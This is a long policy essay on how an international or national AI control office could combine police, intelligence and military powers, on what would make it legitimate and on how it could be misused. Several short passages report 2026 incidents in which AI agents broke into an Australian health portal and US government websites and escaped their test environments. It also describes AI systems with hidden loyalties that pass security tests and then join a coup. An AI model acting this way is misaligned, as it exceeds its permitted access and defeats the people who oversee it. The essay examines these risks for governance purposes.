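*How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, recommended a National Counterterrorism Center that would combine intelligence with planning. The center would assign tasks to the CIA, the FBI and the armed forces and check their progress, but each agency would carry out its own operations. The commissioners worried that even this arrangement "may concentrate too much power in one place". They also wanted the FBI to keep both its law enforcement and intelligence roles, because terrorism investigations quickly turn into criminal ones.

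An AI office on this model would combine what customs officers, electricity companies and spies knew about the missing chips, then choose who should follow up. A judge would still decide whether to issue a warrant, and the police would carry out the search. Judges in many countries can approve an urgent search within hours, so this arrangement would provide much of the speed of a single office without putting every power under one director.

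### Secret information and court evidence

Detectives collect evidence for court, where a defendant can challenge it and ask how they got it. But intelligence services protect their sources, and may prefer losing a case to revealing an informant. If an engineer inside the project told A about the warehouse, a trial might expose her.

A court may also exclude evidence that investigators collected under the wrong rules. American officials feared this after the FBI caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, in 1994. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often that a judge might have decided they were misusing intelligence warrants to build a criminal case. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on whether to exclude the evidence.

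The fear of losing evidence can stop an investigation too. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747. Immigration officers detained him, and the agents wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for a criminal warrant. It told the agents not to open a criminal case, because that might make the intelligence court less willing to approve a search. An intelligence warrant required evidence that Moussaoui worked for a foreign power, and the agents could not find any. Headquarters then decided to deport him without searching the laptop.

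Grewe found no rule against running a criminal case alongside the intelligence one. In October 2001 Congress relaxed the test to require only that foreign intelligence be a "significant purpose" of the surveillance. But an AI office would still have to decide early whether to seek convictions or only to stop a training run. Information from a secret phone tap might justify an urgent search but be useless at trial.

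### Germany's separation rule

Germany separates police and intelligence powers largely because of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, which could spy on people, arrest them and send them to camps without trial. In 1949 the Western Allies let the new West German government create a domestic intelligence office on condition that it had no police authority. This office, the Verfassungsschutz, still cannot make arrests.

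The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) applied a similar principle to information when it reviewed a counter-terrorism database that the police and intelligence services share. The police mostly work in the open under detailed rules, whereas the intelligence services work in secret under looser ones. If the police could freely use what the services collected, they could avoid their own limits. The court therefore allows the two to exchange data only as an exception, for an especially important public interest.

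The court accepted the database's general design but rejected some of the rules about whom it could include. The authorities could not list people merely for endorsing violence, because that would punish an attitude. They also could not list a suspect's contacts in the way the law allowed, because nobody could predict whom the rule would cover. People usually do not know they are in the database, so they have little chance to challenge their inclusion. An AI office would be tempted to keep a similar list. Some AI researchers have dozens of co-authors, so the contacts of a few suspects could include much of the field.

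In November 2026 the German parliament weakened the separation between gathering intelligence and acting on it. The intelligence services' new powers include secretly entering homes, blocking data streams and disabling servers (beck-aktuell, 2026, *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen*). The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats passed the reform, while two opposition parties, the AfD and the Left, warned of a new "secret police" (Rath, 2026, *BND und Verfassungsschutz*). A service that can both find an undeclared data centre and disable its servers has almost no such separation.

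Timu (2026), in *Vom Aufklären zum Abwehren*, objected that an earlier draft kept the police and the Verfassungsschutz apart as organisations but let the Verfassungsschutz act against terrorist threats itself. Timu argues that the constitution gives only the Federal Criminal Police Office the task of averting international terrorism. Foreign intelligence may be a different case. Benamor (2026), in *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett*, writes that its powers to act rest on a different justification, because Germany's foreign and security policy depends on its work.

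Separation has also had a drawback. Goschler (2026), in *Das Trennungsgebot zwischen Misstrauensspiralen und kämpferischer Demokratie*, argues that it encouraged the Verfassungsschutz to watch an ever wider range of activity. This may be because watching seems fairly harmless when the watchers cannot arrest anyone. Now that the service has stronger powers, Goschler wants it to watch only concrete threats. Accepting narrower surveillance in return for stronger powers would also make sense for AI. An office that could only observe might reasonably monitor thousands of data centres, but one that could also disable them should monitor far fewer.

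### Soldiers and police work

The US Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act protects civilians from military rule and reflects a practical difference between soldiers, who train to defeat an enemy, and police officers, who are supposed to use as little force as they can.

The difference caused trouble during the Los Angeles riots of 1992, when the president had lawfully sent in troops. Police officers approaching a house asked the Marines with them for cover, meaning that the Marines should be ready to shoot. The Marines understood the word to mean firing to keep the enemy's head down, and they shot at the house more than 200 times, though nobody was hurt.

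Congress has made exceptions to the rule. For example, the armed forces may help the Justice Department in some emergencies involving nuclear material. Congress could add an exception for AI, but this seems unnecessary for domestic data centres. The people inside would mostly be engineers and technicians, whom ordinary police officers could arrest.

### What the FBI did with two powers

The FBI's history is a better argument for separation. From 1956 to 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups it considered dangerous. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), part of a Senate investigation, counts more than 2,000 approved actions and calls the programme a "sophisticated vigilante operation". The FBI started the programme partly because Supreme Court decisions had limited what the government could do openly against these groups.

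The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and pressed employers to dismiss people for their politics. One letter told the leader of a violent Chicago gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, in the hope that he would retaliate. The FBI also hid microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording, with a note that he took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

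Targets of covert action could not see the evidence against them or dispute it in court, as they could have in a prosecution, and some never learned that the government was responsible. An agency with both police and covert powers can use whichever attracts less scrutiny. Much of this work had little value even by the FBI's own standards. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but the government had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the main laws meant to justify them.

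The targets also changed over time. A witness who had coordinated a plan to expand illegal surveillance told the committee that investigators could move from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign". An AI office might similarly begin with chip smugglers and end up investigating researchers who publicly argue against its rules.

Separate agencies would not have prevented all of the abuses. Congress had barred the CIA from police work, but between 1953 and 1973 it opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters in the United States. Army intelligence kept files on about 100,000 Americans. The committee blamed presidents, attorneys general and Congress for failing to supervise any of these agencies properly. Dividing the powers makes it harder for one director to misuse all of them, but each agency still needs outside supervision.

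### Where a national office would be strong and weak

A government could set up its own AI control office without waiting for a treaty. The government already has courts, police and an army, and within its territory it can normally overcome anyone who resists. If the warehouse were in country A, the police there could get a warrant and search it the same day.

Some of the legal authority already exists. LawAI, a legal research institute, surveyed the American laws that a government could use to oversee frontier AI. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that came up for renewal in September 2025, let the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. The Biden administration used it to require reports on how companies trained and protected powerful models. In theory, a president could also have used it to direct scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions,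 but no president had used that part of the law since the Cold War. LawAI concludes that a complete AI licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

Abroad, the office would lose most of these advantages. A's officers could not search a building in B, so they would have to rely on trade controls, spying or an attack. American trade controls can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But the controls generally do not apply to software that its owner has published, so they could not stop engineers in B from downloading an open model and training it further.

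A national office would also struggle to control its own government. If A's president ordered it to leave the army's AI project alone, the office would probably have to obey. B could then say that A was enforcing limits on everyone except itself, and would have a fair reason to refuse inspections. National offices in several countries could share evidence, as police forces already do through bodies such as Europol, but each would have the same problem.

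### What governments did in 2026

Several governments took action on frontier AI in 2026, mostly without using any of the three powers directly.

| Measure | What it does | Which powers it uses |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, June | Gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release | None; companies consent |
| US export-control order, 12 June | Made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July | Police powers in the background, since breaking export law can be a crime |
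| European Commission's enforcement powers, since 2 August | Let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | A regulator's powers, which partly overlap with those of the police; no arrests |
| White House accord, 29 September | Commits companies to internal controls and outside audits | None; companies promise |

The export-control order was the most forceful measure. The executive order behind the voluntary framework said it did not require licences, but the Commerce Department showed it could still take a model off the market. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

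A government can therefore act fast against a company it could prosecute, without sending anyone to its offices. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. But withdrawing a model from customers is much easier than finding and stopping a secret training run. The public also had little way to judge the government's decisions. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

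The White House accord is much weaker. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it is only "morally binding". Each company's auditor reports to the company's own board, and no public authority receives the results. President Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. The FBI already combines police and intelligence powers, but the accord gives it no new rules to enforce. In December six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

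The incidents of 2026 involved a different problem from the one that hampered the FBI. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of two US government bodies, which OpenAI had failed to notice. Merging police and intelligence services would have done little about either failure. A legal duty to report incidents promptly might have helped in the Australian case, and outside monitoring might have helped in the American one.

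The European Commission has firmer legal authority. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

It would matter less to the people in the warehouse, who may not want customers at all. The AI Act excludes systems built only for military or national security purposes, and it has an exemption for research. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the research exemption also covers the tests from which AI agents escaped. The Commission may soon have to answer that argument, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to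 open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### ControlAI's proposed regulator

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants national regulators with stronger police powers. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the government institutes that test AI models into independent regulators. Developers would need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need another. Companies that built products on a licensed model would need a third kind. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and "criminally pursue" developers who broke its prohibitions.

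The limits on training and on data centres support each other. An unlicensed data centre could have about 100 H100 chips, which would need more than six years at half their peak speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms would weaken this protection, as they weaken every compute threshold, so ControlAI would also ban certain abilities regardless of how much compute a model used. One ban covers AI systems that escape their designated environments, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Another covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. That ban would outlaw much of what leading companies now do, including Anthropic's use of Claude to develop its successors.

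ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) adapts the plan to the United States. Commissioners from both main parties would run the regulator and serve staggered terms, which would make it harder for one president to replace them all at once. Fees from AI companies could fund the regulator, but if it depended on them, it might hesitate to close the companies that paid them. ControlAI advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal protections for Americans would make it hard for those bodies to deal with American companies. The regulator would assess threats and could share its analysis with both.

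ControlAI's plan therefore uses police powers and leaves intelligence and military powers to others. If B adopted it, the plan would work well against a private company in the warehouse. The 4,000 chips there are forty times the limit for an unlicensed data centre, so B's officers would only have to prove that the company was running them without a licence, not that anyone was training a model.

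## What would make a control office legitimate

If B's officers found 4,000 unlicensed chips in the warehouse, the owner might ask what right they had to demand a licence. The officers could reply that B's parliament had passed the law and that voters could replace the parliament. Officers from an international control office could not give this answer, because the world has no parliament, so they would need some other reason why anyone should obey them.

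Legitimacy is the right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) divides this right into two parts. Officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. The people subject to the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason even when one of them seems silly. If a control office were legitimate, a company that thought a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was too low would have a reason to comply while arguing for a higher one.

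An institution can act lawfully without having this right. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, so it could lawfully close every AI project except those of its five permanent members. But it is hard to see why other countries would be morally obliged to help. Some people also think unlawful acts can be legitimate. In 2000, an independent commission concluded that NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia the year before was unlawful but legitimate.

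Public support is also different from legitimacy, since a frightened public might support an office that jailed researchers without trial. But Buchanan and Keohane think support matters in practice, because international institutions do well only if democratic publics believe they are legitimate. They also set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice, because people disagree about what justice requires, and if they refused to support any institution that fell short of it, they would lose the institutions that might help achieve it.

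### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane judge an international institution's legitimacy by several criteria combined. They reject the simplest test, whether states agreed to the institution, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's agreement would also give tyrannies a veto. Worldwide democracy is not available as a test either, because there is no global public that debates common problems and no structure through which it could vote.

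A control office should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, and those states might renew that consent periodically. Without it, there is a strong presumption that the office is illegitimate, though one or two holdouts do not matter. Consent alone is not enough, partly because officials make many decisions that no voter approved.

Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and liberty. Buchanan and Keohane add that when a society creates police and courts, it also creates new ways to hurt people, so protecting physical security then requires due process. A control office with police powers would therefore have to give its suspects fair trials.

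Comparative benefit means providing something that people could not otherwise get. The comparison is with the best feasible alternative, so a control office would have to do better than an inspectorate working with national police. More power would not be enough if the office found no more secret data centres than the inspectorate would.

An institution lacks integrity when there is a glaring gap between what it professes and what it does. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. A control office would have the same fault if it claimed to restrain everyone but left its most powerful member's projects alone.

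Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. Officials must give public reasons for their most important decisions and allow time for critics to respond. Critics must also be able to dispute who holds officials to account and by what standard. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. If officials persistently withhold the information critics need, people may presume that the institution fails the criteria, just as a buyer may presume a car is faulty if the dealer won't let a mechanic inspect it.

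Buchanan and Keohane wrote this standard for institutions that generally do not use coercion. In theories of the state, a right to force people to obey usually requires more. A control office that met the standard would have a good claim to make rules and inspect sites, but would need further justification to force its way into buildings.

### States that never joined

Suppose country C, a democracy, never signed the AI agreement and lets its companies train models above the limit. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the office could still have some authority over C. They argue that a body created to prevent unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war objected. Supporters of a control office could make the same argument about dangerous AI, since a disaster caused by C's models would also kill people who have no vote in C.

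This is a good argument for acting against a project that clearly endangers foreigners, but a weak one for acting against every project above a precautionary limit. War clearly harms people, but experts disagree about whether a training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would harm anybody. B promised to respect the limit even for harmless runs and C did not, so the office would need much stronger evidence of danger to act against C.

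Even a signature may be poor evidence of consent. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would cost it so much. A country that joined an AI agreement because it could not otherwise buy chips would be in a similar position.

The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also fits badly with ongoing consent, because members could still use force against a state that had left. This provision is meant to stop a state from preparing for a race as a member and then withdrawing to run it. But after a state withdrew, members could justify force against it only by the danger, not by its agreement.

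### Secret evidence and the Kadi judgments

A control office could not announce its raids in advance or publish the names of its informants. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness but want a very strong presumption in its favour. They argue that public debate can correct the harm from too much openness, but that citizens have no democratic response to secret acts by officials who do not answer to them.

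Two judgments of the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, suggest how a control office could keep some secrets and still be held accountable. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the EU passed a regulation to do so. Even after reforms in 2006, Kadi could ask the committee to take him off the list but could not argue his own case before it. The committee did not have to show him its evidence or explain a refusal, and any one member could block his removal.

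In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation freezing Kadi's money, as it applied to him, because the authorities had never told him what the evidence was. It left the UN's resolution in place. The judges accepted that the authorities did not have to warn Kadi before the first freeze, since he could have moved his money, but said they had to give him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months while the EU corrected its procedure, according to its summary, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008).

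The European Commission then sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. A lower EU court, the General Court, annulled that decision in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2013 (*The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment*, 2013). The authorities had to prove their allegations. Judges could examine secret evidence and give Kadi a summary of it, but evidence that the authorities withheld even from the judges could not count against him. The Commission had no evidence beyond the UN's summary, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The UN had lifted its own restrictions in 2012, about eleven years after imposing them (FDD, *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman*, 2013).

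An AI office could follow the same procedure. It could seal the warehouse without warning, then give the company its reasons and defend them before a judge who had seen the satellite images and the informant's report. However, the European judges could protect Kadi only inside the EU. A suspect whose property was in a country without independent courts would have had to rely on the committee. The draft treaties also rely on review after the event to discipline states that use force. Such review suits seizures much better than bombing, because a government can return frozen money but cannot undo an air strike.

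Judges see only the cases that reach them, so the office should also publish its overall record. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored sites, about 50 of the 52 alarms were false. If the office announced only its two successes, the public would think the system was almost perfect.

### When nobody can sue

In October 2010 UN peacekeepers arrived at a camp in Haiti from Nepal, where there had been an outbreak of cholera. A contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks, and sewage reached a river that people drank from. By May 2016 cholera had infected almost 780,000 people and killed 9,145, according to Alston (2016), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*. The UN rejected every claim for compensation. It relied on an internal legal opinion and refused to publish it, which is the kind of refusal Buchanan and Keohane warn about.

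A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from lawsuits but also requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. Victims of Haiti's cholera epidemic sued the UN in New York, arguing that it could not have immunity without providing a way to settle their claims. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a US appeals court ruled against them because nothing in the convention makes immunity depend on meeting that requirement. The UN therefore had a duty that the victims could not enforce. That August, it accepted "moral responsibility" and promised them help. UN human rights experts later objected that asking governments for charity was entirely different from paying a legal debt, according to Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic complaint prompts UN experts to urge justice for Haiti cholera epidemic*.

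The UN's immunity also protected it after the massacre at Srebrenica. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the town, a UN "safe area" guarded by Dutch peacekeepers, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. Relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands. The Dutch courts upheld the UN's immunity, and in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands* (2013) the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the relatives' right to a court. It reasoned that letting national judges rule on the Security Council's military operations would allow individual states to interfere with those operations.

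The Netherlands had no such immunity in its own courts. In 2019 its Supreme Court held the state liable for 10 per cent of the losses suffered by the families of about 350 men who had sheltered in the Dutch compound, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if Dutch soldiers had let them stay. The families won compensation only because they could sue a government as well as the UN. If an international office had its own soldiers, their victims might have nobody to sue.

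A control office would still need some immunity, because B's government could otherwise have a local judge order the inspectors out. The founding treaty could give the office immunity from national courts, provided it accepted the rulings of an independent claims tribunal. Compensation for a mistaken pause could be affordable. If the office stopped all 4,000 chips for 21 days and paid their owner $2 an hour for each, it would owe about $4 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget.

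### Experts and unequal votes

Somebody also has to choose the compute threshold. Nabil points out in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that there is no scientific consensus on long-term AI risks, and that a handful of countries and companies have most of the expertise. The people best able to set a limit may therefore work for the companies it restricts, or for a government that wants to hold back a rival.

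*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* discusses a different test of legitimacy, which is whether an institution helps people act on reasons they already have. This test offers a respectable argument for letting experts decide anyway. A patient who wants to get well usually does better by following a doctor's advice than by guessing. Similarly, a developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe might do better by accepting an expert panel's limit than by relying on its own judgement.

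Relying on experts works for technical questions, such as how much compute a dangerous ability requires, but not for deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose the experts agreed that a limit ten times lower would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, but would delay a useful group of medical models by five years. They could not judge from technical knowledge alone whether the lower risk was worth the delay. They could publish a proposed limit and answer objections, but representatives of the people affected should make the decision.

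Most of those people live in countries without frontier AI. A UN advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Chesterman, who worked on the body's report, says many developing countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its misuse. A strict limit could deprive them of useful models, and a loose one would expose them to the same catastrophe as everyone else. Requiring the consent of democracies doesn't solve this problem, because rich democracies answer to their own voters.

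Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a world AI organisation in which every state has an equal vote. An advisory council would also give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice. Equal votes are a crude form of fairness, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Legitimacy probably does not require them. But countries without frontier AI should at least be able to challenge the limit, receive a reasoned answer and ask for inspections in the United States and China. Otherwise they would have to trust the two powers to be honest.

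### The argument from emergency

Someone who expects a single AI system to kill everybody may think a control office could do without all these requirements. Firefighters do not ask a homeowner's permission to put out a fire that could destroy the whole street. If the office prevented human extinction, the people it saved would have little reason to complain that nobody had consulted them.

Buchanan and Keohane accept part of this argument. They say that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might still be legitimate even if it failed one or two of their three substantive criteria (moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity). This would hold only if there were no feasible alternative, the consequences of having no institution were grim enough, and people had reason to believe that the institution could and would correct its faults. The last condition excludes an office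 that uses the emergency to avoid ever answering for its conduct.

Firefighters also have advantages that an AI office would lack. Everyone can see the fire, a law passed in calmer times tells them what they may do, and they leave when the fire is out. In AI, people would disagree about whether there was an emergency, so much depends on who could declare one. An office that gained powers from an emergency would have an incentive to find one. The draft treaties effectively let whichever member is most afraid decide. A council would be more impartial but slower.

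One compromise would let the office's director order a short pause alone, because a pause is easy to reverse. The council would then have to confirm it within days. Destroying equipment would always need the council's approval in advance. This would not satisfy those who think the council might be too slow to prevent a catastrophe, but a pause would at least give the council more time to decide.

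Ending an emergency can be harder than declaring one. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because American presidents can renew such declarations every year. In 2019 Congress voted to end a different emergency, on the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution. Under South Africa's constitution, by contrast, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 per cent. Courts can also rule on whether the emergency is valid.

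An AI office could adopt the South African rules, but they point to a problem with the emergency argument, which is that its supporters do not expect the danger to pass in a few months. Better algorithms make a dangerous model cheaper to build each year, so by their reasoning the emergency would last for decades. A power that lasts that long is a form of government, and people need a chance to accept or reject it. The emergency argument can justify stopping a particular training run before everyone has agreed, but not a permanent office that nobody can vote out.

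### Which designs come closest

None of the published designs meets the whole standard, and they fall short in different places.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Works through national laws, and states can leave | Military projects are exempt |
| Coalition Technical Body (Scher and colleagues) | Emergency limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them | The United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites |
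| ISIA (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | A majority can order an inspection in any member state | Members can use force without prior approval, even against states that have left |
| AI police (Turchin) | Might act quickly | One government rules everyone else without their consent |

The best candidate would combine parts of several designs. National regulators would use police powers at home, under their own courts. An international inspectorate would check every member, including the great powers, and a majority of its council could order an inspection, as in the ISIA. The inspectorate would have a claims tribunal and no soldiers. This arrangement comes closest to being legitimate because people who were coerced would usually know which government had ordered it, and could challenge that government in court or vote against it.

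It would work less well in a country without independent courts or free elections. If B were such a country, the warehouse owner could appeal to the international tribunal against the inspectors, but would have little protection from B's police.

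## How a control office could be misused

A control office could start with fair courts and broad consent and still be misused later, because the powers that uncover a secret data centre have many other uses. Turchin, who designed the "AI police", does not recommend his own plan. He thinks a superpower that carried it out would more likely have nationalist or sectarian goals than an interest in AI safety. Corrupt officials might take the profits for themselves and leave everyone else with the losses. He also fears that a highly centralised system for monitoring everyone may have a blind spot at its own centre.

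### Capture and selective enforcement

A powerful member can capture an office without controlling every official. It may be enough that the office needs the member's money, staff or intelligence, and that the director knows it. In 2000 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) unanimously reappointed José Bustani, its first Director-General. Two years later the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to inspections and weakened the case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003 an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but the OPCW had already replaced him.

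An AI control office that relied on its members for intelligence would be easy to steer. A member country could do so without lying, by handing over files on its rivals and withholding information about its own companies.

The result would be selective enforcement, which is hard to prove because every individual case may be sound. Suppose 20 sites are breaking the rules, ten in A and ten in B, and the office has the staff to investigate five. If all five are in B, each owner is guilty, and a court that hears one case at a time will see nothing wrong. But the chance of a random selection producing that result is less than 2 per cent. Only somebody who knew about all 20 sites could notice the pattern. The International Criminal Court has faced a similar suspicion. Until 2022 everyone it had publicly charged was African, although several African governments had asked it to investigate.

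### Stolen secrets and political surveillance

Trager and colleagues propose keeping international inspectors out of the leading laboratories because they fear leaks to rival states. Inspectors could also sell what they learned or take it to a new employer, and governments could place spies among the staff, as the United States reportedly did among UNSCOM's technicians.

Even if its officials were honest, a control office would collect in one place the secrets that thieves now have to steal from many companies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. If hackers stole model weights that the control office had seized, the control office would have helped spread the systems it was supposed to contain.

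To enforce a ban on research, the office would also keep files on the people best qualified to criticize it. An official could use the office's existing powers to silence them by plausibly claiming that their criticism showed an intention to break the rules.

The FBI's COINTELPRO shows that this can happen in a democracy. More recently, Poland's anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus, spyware that its maker sells to governments for use against terrorists and serious criminals. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, when he was running the main opposition party's election campaign.

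### A monopoly on the strongest AI

An office that enforces a ban could end up with AI that nobody else is allowed to have. It might seize models as evidence or run its own exempt project. Its advantage would grow as long as the ban worked. If the exempt project's algorithms became three times as efficient every year and everyone else's did not improve, after five years the project would get 243 times as much from each chip.

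Exemptions for others create a similar problem. A company with the only permit to train large models would have no competitors, so it could afford to pay officials a great deal to keep others from getting permits.

A joint international project would not necessarily avoid the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful relative to any member state. Yet Scher and colleagues make such a project, under global monitoring, one of the conditions for ending the restrictions they propose.

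Turchin points out that giving up advanced AI has a cost too, because without it the enforcers might not foresee new dangers.

### A coup by the office's own officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a few people who control advanced AI could use it to gain political power. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

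The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that a military robot could pass its security tests and then join a coup once the army was using it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at hacking, designing weapons, persuasion and strategy. A control office with an exempt AI project would be especially vulnerable to this last danger, because its job would be to stop anyone else from having such systems.

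*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could reduce the risks if it took direct control of AGI development. It includes an internal coup among the crises the project should plan for, and says the response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. If the plotters belonged to a control office with its own armed forces, another military would have to stop them.

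### Whether misrule could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government, unlike most dictatorships, might never end. He pointed out on the economics website Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao's death.

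Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. It needs new leaders who still believe in it, but while free countries exist, it also has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind. This exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut those ideas out.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone frightened by his chapter was taking him too seriously. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for creating such a government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that the victims of a world government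 could not escape by moving abroad.

Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post, replied that a world government would also deprive a would-be despot of the foreign enemies that despots use to justify extraordinary powers. But a despot in charge of an AI office could cite the threat of hidden data centres instead, because nobody can prove that there are none.

Caplan's argument applies fully to Turchin's AI police, which would put one government in control of the world. It applies much less to the draft treaties, under which countries would keep their own armies, newspapers and elections. People living under a dictatorship could therefore still see that others lived better.

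A worldwide limit on AI could affect Caplan's mechanism in two opposite ways. A closed dictatorship would fall behind more slowly if free countries could not build better AI either. But the limit might also keep a dictator from solving the succession problem with AI systems that kept enforcing his orders after his death. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview published on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the broader risk that totalitarians could capture institutions built to prevent global disasters. It judges such outcomes not particularly likely but too plausible to dismiss.

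### Testing the safeguards

No safeguard blocks every route to misuse, and each has a cost when the office is right to act.

| Safeguard | Helps most against | Helps little against | What it could slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI development by the office | A monopoly on AI | Selective enforcement | Finding hidden projects with the best AI |
| Divided command | A coup by officials | Theft of secrets | Raids that need several agencies |
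| States able to block or halt the office | Capture by one member | Selective enforcement, which it may worsen | Action against the friends of those states |
| Outside audit | Selective enforcement and political surveillance | A coup already under way | Urgent cases, if auditors must approve them first |
| Fixed terms | A director who will not leave | A member that controls appointments | Long investigations when the leadership changes |
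| Exit conditions | Abuse that would otherwise be permanent | Abuse before the exit date | Enforcement as the end approaches |

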